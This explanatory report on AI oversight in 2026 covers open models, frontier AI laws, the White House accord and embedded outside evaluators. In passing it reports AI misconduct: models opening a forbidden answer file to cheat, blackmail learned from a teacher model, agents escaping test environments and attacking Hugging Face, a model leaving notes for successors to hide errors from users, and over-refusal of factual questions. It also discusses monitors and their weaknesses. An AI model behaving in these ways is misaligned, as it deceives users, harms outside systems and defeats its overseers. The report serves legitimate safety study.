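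Olmo still helped to explain the date confusion and blackmail. Engels and Nanda, who work at Google DeepMind, compared the later stages of Gemini's training with Olmo's. In one of these stages, a model learns from example answers written by another model, the teacher. Both behaviours came largely from the teacher. For some small sets of questions, replacing the teacher's answers with another model's removed the behaviour, but deleting the questions did not. The study needed both Ai2's open training materials and access to Gemini that few outsiders have.

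Goodfire's own safety research has the same limitation. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes an experiment in which Goodfire gave models mathematics puzzles and a file of answers, and told them not to open the file. Ordinary training rewarded correct answers, and the models learned to open the file almost every time. Goodfire then penalised this behaviour using a probe, a tiny AI model that monitors the inside of the larger model for signs of cheating. The company says this sharply reduces cheating.

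So far, Goodfire has tested the technique only on models about 1/300th the size of frontier systems. If a frontier model has 3 trillion parameters, as Grok 4 reportedly does, the tested models have about 10 billion, which is between the two sizes of Olmo 3. Goodfire expects the technique to work better in larger models because it thinks they represent concepts more clearly, but only someone with access to a frontier model can test whether this is true.

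### Dependence on companies and donors

Even fully open models rely partly on companies. Ai2 trained Olmo 3 on Nvidia chips and adapted its tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, from one of OpenAI's. Some of Olmo 3's later training data consists of long reasoning examples that another model wrote. Engels and Nanda's results suggest this is risky, since a model can pick up unwanted behaviour from the model that wrote the examples, even after researchers filter them. If that model belongs to a company that keeps its training data secret, outsiders can trace the behaviour to the model but not to the data it was trained on.

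Ai2 also builds directly on company models. It started from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B to make DR Tulu 2, a system for answering research questions released in December 2026, according to Gigazine's *わずか40億パラメーターで100倍規模の大型AIモデルに匹敵する調査能力を備えた「DR Tulu 2」が登場*. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* describes the system as "fully open". Outsiders can study Ai2's part of the training but not necessarily Alibaba's, since Alibaba did not disclose the original training data for its earlier Qwen 3 models.

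The project did reduce dependence on a paid web search service. Each training run for the previous version cost about $5,000 in search fees. Ai2 replaced the live searches with a collection of saved pages, so other groups can now repeat the training without paying those fees.

Depending on donors can be as serious a problem. Ai2's money came first from Paul Allen's company and later from his estate, and most of it now comes from a $3.1 billion foundation set up under his instructions. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI*, the foundation prefers applied AI to expensive frontier research. It is also replacing annual funding with grants for specific proposals. Microsoft has hired Ai2's former chief executive, Ali Farhadi, and Hanna Hajishirzi, who led the Olmo project, though both will keep their university posts.

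陳 reports in *開源AI在美國涼了！Ai2大砍投入資金 核心團隊幾乎全員投奔微軟* that Ai2 has cut its spending on open models. Bill Hilf, the chair of its board, said that a nonprofit can hardly compete using charitable money when companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. The $152 million project's entire five-year budget would pay for only about a fifth of the computing for one training run on the scale of Grok 4.

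Ai2's interim chief executive, Peter Clark, has promised that the institute will keep its commitments to Nvidia and the NSF. Ai2 has continued to release open models, but Olmicro and DR Tulu 2 have at most 4 billion parameters, compared with 32 billion for the largest Olmo 3. Ai2 designed Olmicro for researchers with little computing power, so the models' size doesn't prove that it has given up on larger ones.

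## Which developers the law covers

The main laws on advanced AI cover developers based on how much computing they use for training, how much revenue they have and whether they release a model, regardless of whether they say they aim to build AGI. California, New York and Illinois cover anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP, but put most of the duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The European Union has a lower threshold, 10^25 FLOP, but its rules mainly cover models that developers put on the European market. A trading firm that trained a very large general model for its own use would therefore fall under the state laws but probably not the European one.

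Few universities or nonprofits need an exemption from the state laws, because their models are too small. Training Olmo 3 32B took about 1 percent of the computation that would bring its developer under those laws.

### How laws select developers

A computing threshold applies to anyone whose training run uses more than a set number of operations. Developers can estimate that number from the size of the model and its training data, so they know before they start whether the law will apply. At $2 an hour for an H100 chip, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million and a run of 10^25 about $14 million.

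An early draft published by the New York State Senate applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models, including more than $5 million on at least one of them. A spending threshold is harder to apply because two developers may pay very different prices for the same chips.

In the three American states, a developer's revenue determines how many duties it has, not whether the law applies. The developer must include the revenue of its affiliates, meaning companies that control it, that it controls, or that have the same controlling owner. DeepSeek's founder also controls the hedge fund High-Flyer, whose estimated revenue for 2025 would put DeepSeek above the limit if DeepSeek trained a large enough model and the state had jurisdiction.

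The European Union bases its rules on product law, under which most duties begin when a company offers a product on the market. Laws can also exempt an activity, such as scientific research, or a type of institution, such as universities.

### The rules in December 2026

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^25 FLOP for the strictest duties | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
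| Revenue threshold for more duties | None | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Start date | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; many duties from 2028 |

The EU AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can competently do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that a model counts if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. The model's developer must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

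The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning it could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. Developers can contest the presumption, and the Commission can extend these duties to smaller models that it considers equally capable. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market in August 2025.

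California's law was the first of the state laws to take effect. Under the text in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a model is a frontier model only if it exceeds the computing threshold, is trained on broad data, is designed for general output and can be adapted to many tasks. Computing used for later changes to the model counts towards the total.

Every frontier developer in California must publish a short report when it releases a model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models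 internally. Only large developers face the law's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out that California makes developers publish information that the EU requires them to give to regulators.

New York copied most of these definitions in the final RAISE Act, which the governor signed in March 2026. The amended text from the New York State Senate limits the law to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Large developers must register with the state and help pay for the office that supervises them. Privately held developers must name everyone who owns 5 percent or more. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations. The registration portal opened on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026),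 and developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. A new centre at Binghamton University, a state university, will evaluate advanced AI systems and help review the companies' frameworks.

Illinois passed its law in July 2026. The law's thresholds are materially identical to those of the other two states, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Its main addition is an annual audit of large developers by an independent third party. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says this requirement starts in January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The duty to publish a safety framework also starts in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

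Like California's earlier SB 53, the Illinois law requires large developers to let staff report concerns anonymously and to give them monthly updates, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also says these whistleblower rules go further than California's.

Congress could still replace these state rules. By late November 2026 no federal statute overrode state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, also uses the 10^26 threshold. As introduced in July, it would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. One of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed in November that stricter state laws survive, but the other, a Republican, had not agreed to the changes, according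 to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a Senate draft that would override state AI laws and go further than any of the state laws by letting the federal government block a model.

### Six invented developers

The table applies the four laws to six invented developers, assuming each has a connection to the EU and all three states. The Illinois column uses only that law's computing and revenue tests, except for the government laboratory.

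| Developer | Training compute | Annual revenue | EU AI Act | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large technology company that sells its model | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | $50 billion | Covered, strictest duties | Covered, all duties | Covered, all duties | Large developer |
| Start-up that sells its model | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | $20 million | Covered, strictest duties | Covered, basic duties | Covered, basic duties | Smaller developer |
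| Trading firm that uses a general model only internally | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | $10 billion | Probably not covered; unclear if it serves clients | Covered as a large developer | Covered as a large developer | Large developer |
| University consortium that shares a model among its members for research | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | $30 million | Exempt if research is the only purpose | Covered, basic duties | Unclear | Smaller developer |
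| Nonprofit that releases open weights, data and code | 2 × 10^24 FLOP | $100 million | Probably covered, reduced duties | Not covered | Not covered | Below the threshold |
| Federal government laboratory that uses a model internally | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | None | Not covered | Probably not covered | Not covered | Probably not covered |

The European and American approaches differ most in how they treat the trading firm. The state laws define a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to, so the firm would have to publish a safety framework and register in New York even if no outsider ever used its model. Much of the secrecy that some writers expect from such a firm would be illegal under these laws.

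The firm could avoid these duties if its model learned only from prices and orders, because the law covers only models designed for general output. A model that learned from news, company reports and prices would be harder to classify, and the firm would be the first to judge whether the law covered it. The model would also need a lot of computing. The GPUs at Jane Street's Texas site would take about eight months to two years to reach 10^26 FLOP, depending on their speed.

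The EU AI Act covers a firm that uses its model only internally if that use counts as placing the model on the market. The Act's preamble excludes purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A firm trading its own money seems to qualify for this exclusion, but a hedge fund that uses the model to manage clients' savings might not. Under the preamble, models with systemic risk should also always be subject to the relevant obligations, so even the exclusion of a firm trading its own money is not completely certain.

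Whether New York's RAISE Act exempts the consortium depends on the consortium's legal form and members. The law exempts accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research, but only those "in New York State", a limit that Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* omits from its summary. A consortium with its own legal identity may not count as a university. Legislators exempted one consortium, Empire AI, by name, which suggests they did not want to rely on the general exemption to cover it.

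California's law does not exempt universities, so the consortium would have to report critical incidents there. A large university that trained the same model by itself could have the same duties as a technology company, because the law counts all gross revenue, and tuition and hospital income could put the university over $500 million.

The nonprofit's model falls under a European exemption for open-source models, so the nonprofit doesn't have to prepare documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. It would still need a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. A model trained with just over five times as much computing would lose the exemption. The law may not apply to the nonprofit at all, because placing a model on the market requires a "commercial activity", though the model can be free.

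A laboratory run by the federal government falls outside New York's law, which applies only to nongovernmental bodies. California's law does not define "person", but it probably doesn't cover the laboratory either, because states generally cannot regulate federal agencies directly. A laboratory run by a contractor might be covered. For example, the company that runs Oak Ridge National Laboratory is nongovernmental and is jointly owned by the University of Tennessee and Battelle, a nonprofit. Even then, California's law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

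### Reasons for the exemptions and objections to them

The computing and revenue thresholds are mainly meant to avoid what California's legislators called "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Very large models also tend to be the most capable, so a computing threshold focuses regulators on the models most likely to cause a catastrophe. Only a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

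Training compute is an imperfect measure of what a model can do, though. DeepSeek's reported budget for its best-known model would buy roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a twentieth of the state threshold. Developers can also use distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the original RAISE Act covered distilled models but the final version does not. Outsiders may also find it hard to check whether a model exceeds the threshold, because many developers do not publish their training compute.

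California's legislators acknowledged that smaller companies' models might become dangerous. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from 2027 and to consider whether outsiders can verify them.

The revenue threshold protects companies that may not be able to afford a compliance department. But a start-up that can spend $280 million on computing for one training run, as the invented one did, can probably afford to write a safety framework. Investors can give a laboratory billions of dollars before it sells anything, and their money doesn't count as revenue. A threshold based on spending would fit such companies better.

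Rules that begin at release leave researchers free to experiment, and most products harm people only after they are sold. But AI models can cause harm during testing, before such rules apply. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta have disclosed similar incidents. The states' rules on internal use address this problem more directly than a rule based on release.

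Universities have a good case for lighter rules. They publish much of their work, seldom have lawyers available for a research project, and might drop useful safety research if it brought new legal duties. But a model is no safer because a university trained it, and New York's exemption applies however much computing a university uses. Some professors also work for companies, which makes it harder to tell academic research from product development. For now the exemption probably makes little difference, because even the whole of Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer would need about 17 months to reach 10^26 FLOP.

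The EU justifies its exemption for open-source models by reasoning that publication already gives outsiders much of the information that formal documents would contain. This is convincing for a fully open model but less so for one with only open weights. The exemption ends at 10^25 FLOP, and there is a good reason for this limit, since developers cannot recall downloaded weights, which makes a dangerous open model harder to deal with than a closed one.

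Governments exempt their own laboratories partly because defence research is secret and already has separate oversight. The EU AI Act excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging how good the separate oversight is, and a state laboratory could lose control of a model as easily as a company could.

### The White House accord

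On 29 September 2026, the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to *Infosecurity Magazine*, they agreed to four kinds of control:

- internal checks on what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release
- an internal team that tests those checks
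- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the results and makes sure the company fixes any problems

A list of names avoids arguments about computing thresholds or what counts as a release, but it leaves out everyone who did not sign. Amazon, Microsoft and Safe Superintelligence made no commitment under the accord, and neither did any trading firm, university or foreign developer. None of the six invented developers would be bound unless it signed.

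The signatories are not legally bound either. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that it contains no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as telling the companies to press ahead and police themselves.

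The accord includes an external audit and a board committee, which neither California nor New York requires. It also says that it may make sense to turn its commitments into law. Until then, a company that ignored them would risk only its reputation and its relations with the White House, unless it also broke a state law.

### What financial supervisors examine

Supervisors already ask banks and trading firms about their computer models. One of the supervisors' main concerns is that faulty software might flood a market with orders. In August 2012 a faulty program at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined it $12 million for breaking a 2010 rule that requires brokers with direct access to a market to put automatic limits on their orders. European rules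 require firms to test their trading algorithms and to be able to cancel all their orders at once.

These controls work the same way for simple and sophisticated programs. A limit on order size will stop an oversized order whether it came from a three-line rule or a general AI, so the supervisor has little reason to find out how intelligent the program is.

Supervision of "model risk", the danger that a bank will lose money by relying on a faulty model, is closer to AI evaluation. In 2011, American banking regulators advised banks to keep a list of their models, document how they work and have them tested by people who did not build them. For a model that predicts which borrowers will repay their loans, the testers might compare its past predictions with what the borrowers did.

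This kind of test works best for a model with a defined purpose. A general model has no single purpose, and the most serious questions about it may be unrelated to the bank's business. A tester checking whether a model summarises loan applications accurately would not normally ask whether it could deceive the people monitoring it or help someone make a biological weapon. The guidance also does not cover most hedge funds and trading firms, because it was written for banks.

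Supervisors also examine a financial firm's dependence on outside suppliers. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, financial firms must keep a register of their technology contracts, and European authorities can directly oversee suppliers that many firms depend on. In November 2025, the authorities chose the first of these suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Supervisors are mainly concerned with whether banks could keep working if a supplier failed. They might therefore ask what a bank would do if OpenAI withdrew a model, but would have less reason to ask how OpenAI trained it.

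Financial supervisors can routinely demand records from the firms they supervise, which most AI regulators cannot do. An SEC examiner could therefore find a trading firm's general AI project before anyone else did. But a firm could follow every trading rule while building a model that was dangerous in other ways.

New York's Department of Financial Services supervises banks and insurers and also runs the office that enforces the RAISE Act. The office gets its powers over AI developers from that law, so it does not have to show that a model threatens clients or markets. The invented trading firm would have to register with the office because of its model, whatever the firm traded. Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states could also share developers' confidential safety reports through an existing platform for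 financial regulators.

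## Whether concentration makes oversight easier or harder

Concentration makes the leading AI developers easier for governments to find, but it also makes outsiders depend on a few companies for most of what they know about the most capable models. A regulator can supervise a handful of companies far more closely than several hundred, and in a simple model of competition, fewer rivals usually take fewer risks. But the companies decide who may test their unreleased models and what the testers may see. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily let outside evaluators work inside their offices, with more access than outsiders usually get, but no law requires the companies to keep these evaluators.

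### The case for a few large developers

The argument that concentration helps oversight has four premises:

1. Only a few developers can train the most capable models.
2. Those models pose the most serious risks.
3. A government can identify their developers and supervise each one closely.
4. Developers with fewer competitors are under less pressure to neglect safety.

One frontier training run needs hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing, which supports the claim that there are few such developers. The supply of chips is even more concentrated. According to Stanford HAI, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, and Nvidia's products account for over 60 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. A government that wanted to know who could build a frontier model could therefore start by asking a few suppliers who their largest customers are.

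The claim about risk is reasonable for now, but it has exceptions. A small model can be trained to imitate a large one. Anyone can also modify an open-weight model after its release, so supervising the original developer does not control what others do with it.

Large companies are also easier to hold responsible when something goes wrong. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and alleged that it was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A state could hardly investigate several hundred small laboratories in the same detail.

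Supervision also takes fewer people when there are fewer developers. Six outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic. Placing six at each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would take 36 evaluators, while placing six at each of the 72 projects in the 2020 survey would take 432.

### How competition could increase risk

The premise about competition has a mathematical version. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. The race has four steps:

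1. Chance gives each team a capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ. Every value is equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds the AI.
4. The AI succeeds with probability s, where s is the winner's safety level, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

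Suppose team A has a capability of 1.5 and chooses complete safety, which gives it a score of 0.5. Team B has a capability of 1.2 but chooses a safety level of 0.6, so it scores 0.6 and wins. The chance of disaster is then 40 percent, whereas it would have been zero if team A had won.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

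Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, and that all n teams choose the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, instead of letting an equally careful rival win, is worth s × e to the team, so it expects to gain εse/μ. But the team wins one time in n, and when it does, the chance of disaster is now higher by ε. This costs it ε/n on average. The gain and the cost are equal when:

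s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If this is 1 or more, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, adding teams makes all of them less careful. A team in a crowded race is unlikely to win, so it is unlikely to suffer from its own carelessness, but it gains as much as before from cutting corners.

The researchers also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas to two examples. When μ is 2 and e is 1, rivalry is extreme and a team can gain a lot by taking risks. When μ is 5 and e is 0.5, rivalry is weaker and skill matters more.

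| What the teams know | 2 teams (μ = 2, e = 1) | 5 teams (μ = 2, e = 1) | 2 teams (μ = 5, e = 0.5) | 5 teams (μ = 5, e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean a higher chance of disaster. In the one exception, where teams know only their own capability, the chance falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1 percent with five. Only teams with low capability take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is less likely to have low capability than the better of two.

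Information about capability also tends to increase the risk. Oversight that publishes how close each developer is to a powerful AI could therefore speed up the race. A confidential report to a regulator would avoid this problem. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust each other and reach agreements.

### Where the race model fails

The model has one race with one winner. Real companies release new AI systems every few months, several can make money at once, and one that falls behind can catch up. They may therefore have less reason to gamble on any single release. The whole industry can also learn from a small accident before a large one happens.

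In the model, precautions only slow a team down. In practice, they can also benefit a company, because customers want AI systems that follow instructions and a serious failure can lead to a lawsuit. These incentives are weaker for harms to people who are not customers, and a company might underestimate a danger that has never occurred.

The teams in the model also choose their safety levels separately, with no government to set a minimum. Real companies sometimes cooperate. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of tests on each other's models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than Anthropic's own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with simulated requests to design biological weapons. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions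 in tests of factual accuracy. Two companies can arrange such an exchange more easily than 50 can, so having few developers may help safety in a way the model leaves out.

Finally, capability in the model is a matter of luck, while real developers gain much of theirs by buying chips and hiring staff. If two companies merged, the new company might be more capable than either was before and still face the same rivals.

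These differences make the percentages in the table useless as forecasts, but the basic incentive is plausible. The model gives only limited support to the present level of concentration. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and several Chinese companies all compete to build the most capable models. Although that is few companies for a regulator to oversee, it is many by the model's standards. In the example with extreme rivalry and no information about capability, going from five teams to four would reduce the chance of disaster only from 60 to 50 percent.

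### The case against depending on a few developers

The argument that concentration weakens oversight also has four premises:

1. The leading developers keep much of the information that outsiders need to themselves.
2. Many of the people who could interpret it work for the developers or depend on them.
3. Outsiders need a developer's consent to examine its unreleased models.
4. When there are few leading developers, an outsider who is unwelcome at one has few others to turn to.

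An industry of five companies could be as open or as secretive as an industry of 500, but secrecy does more damage when there are few developers. If one of 500 similar companies refused to describe its training methods, researchers could still learn about such methods from the others.

### What developers disclose

Published training code became much rarer in the early 2020s. According to Stanford HAI, about as many notable models in 2020 had open-source training code as had none available, but 80 of the 95 models in its original count for 2025 were released without training code. Customers could use 45 of the 95 only through an API, which lets their software send requests to a model on the developer's computers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not publish the number of parameters, amount of training data or training time for several of their largest models.

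Researchers at Stanford and other universities also run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose their data sources, computing power and risk tests. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025.

The fall probably overstates how much companies changed. In 2025 the researchers added new indicators and made several existing ones harder to satisfy. They also scored four companies for the first time, and all four scored below average: DeepSeek got 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without these four the average would have been about 49, so they account for about half of the fall.

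Some companies did become less open. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Only 30 percent of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to report on their own practices, down from 74 percent the year before. Of the nine companies with scores for both years, seven lost points. Meta lost 29 and Mistral lost 37, though the stricter indicators make even these comparisons uncertain.

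The index offers little evidence that being large makes a company more secretive. IBM, a very large company, scored 95, the highest in the index's history. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to aim for a high one. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses were much more open than the rest, perhaps because business customers ask more questions before they buy.

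### Who has the skill to check

Outsiders can find serious problems when they have access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety research group, spent three weeks in 2026 testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found several new weaknesses.

METR also publicly disagreed with Anthropic over the company's report on the risk that its models could cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* finds that the report does not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic's evidence included a survey about how people used its model. METR objected to the sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions, and argued that the results revealed little about the overall risk. METR (2026) published both its original review and the updated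 one, with an appendix explaining the differences.

The shortage is therefore more of people than of ability. METR alone has examined models or safety practices at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so evaluation is concentrated too. Developers also recruit the people who study them. Kevin Klyman, a lead researcher on the transparency index, joined Google in October 2025. The team had already settled that year's scores, and a colleague independently reviewed his contributions, but the team still lost an experienced researcher to a company it scores.

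### What access outside evaluators get

An evaluator may only be able to send questions to a finished model, or may also receive its training data, earlier versions and internal test results. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that evaluators often have limited access to models and little information or time, which makes their conclusions less certain. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means.

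Evaluators with access to a model during training can find problems that are hard to see later. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol, while still in training, had begun to leave instructions for later versions to hide errors from users. An evaluator who saw only the finished model might have missed this.

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models, but developers have often controlled what evaluators could publish. METR (2025) reviewed the methods OpenAI used to assess its open-weight gpt-oss models, and OpenAI read the review before publication. METR says it did not change its conclusions, but it removed a reference to an earlier draft of OpenAI's paper because OpenAI considers such drafts confidential.

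The terms have since improved for evaluators. For METR's first report on risks across several companies, in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' reasoning. The companies could decide which private evidence METR disclosed but had no control over the rest of the text. An evaluator that works with four companies can also compare them, which it couldn't do if only one existed.

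### Oversight in 2026

After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let METR and Redwood examine what had happened, and both published reports in August, according to Fortune. Within weeks, independent experts could therefore check OpenAI's account of a serious failure. But their reports are not evidence that outside evaluators could have prevented the attack.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests AI models by agreement with their developers. It sometimes gets access that few other outsiders have. OpenAI describes cyber tests in which the institute switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, to measure what the model could do. The institute also gave the model internet access, as a real attacker would.

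Such tests also create risks. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that its models had accessed the public internet during cyber tests by the institute and by Irregular, a security company that had meant to isolate its tests. Outside evaluators therefore need strong security too, and a developer could cite such an accident as a reason to give them less access.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), six METR staff received company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk evaluators. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November.

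The table shows the main terms of four arrangements at the two companies. The terms for Anthropic come from Infobae and from UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators can see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's lowest tier, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio | Enough for a narrow review | Anthropic must approve it |
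| Anthropic's middle tier | More information | The evaluators; they need no approval |
| Anthropic's highest tier (METR) | Nearly as much as an employee, except customer data, legal advice and model architecture | METR; Anthropic can remove information in narrow categories set in advance |
| OpenAI's pilot with Apollo Research | Material relevant to agreed questions, for certain models and periods | Apollo; OpenAI can limit the evidence it includes |

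If METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much information, it can say so publicly without revealing it. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds its models' architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. METR's team inside Anthropic cannot share what it learns even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

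OpenAI's evaluators have narrower tasks and less time. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them or their successors under control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will study alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good answers. Goodfire will also publish its findings, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so it is closer to a technical service than an audit.

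Some researchers say this falls well short of Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not already approved. Employees may be less willing to report a problem if their employer will know whom they spoke to.

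OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Apollo may suggest other employees to interview and may publicly explain the limits on its work. OpenAI also agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners and notes that OpenAI started the programme voluntarily, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge.

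Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the cybersecurity firm Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that a team of this size would spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. Krell had not seen the arrangement from the inside, but METR will certainly have to choose what to examine.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the bank examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that an examiner's authority comes from law, so a bank cannot dismiss one whose findings it dislikes, whereas METR is inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. Contracts may protect the evaluators for a time, but either company could decline to renew them.

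The events of 2026 support parts of both arguments. Because there were only a few leading developers, one company's pledge put visible pressure on another to match it, and a few skilled organisations could cover much of the frontier. But OpenAI decided for itself how to carry out its pledge, and its critics could do little except complain.

### If the research were more dispersed

If the same research took place in several hundred universities, nonprofits and small companies, some checks would already exist. University review boards could consider risky experiments in advance, other scientists could criticise published results, and public funders could set conditions. The European Union's funding rules, for example, restricted the Human Brain Project to civilian purposes.

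These checks do not reach everyone. Fitzgerald and colleagues found that university projects in particular had done relatively little about AGI safety, even though they published more of their code than companies did. Small companies and hobbyists have no review boards and little reason to submit papers. Public code also lets people anywhere work on AGI without telling anyone.

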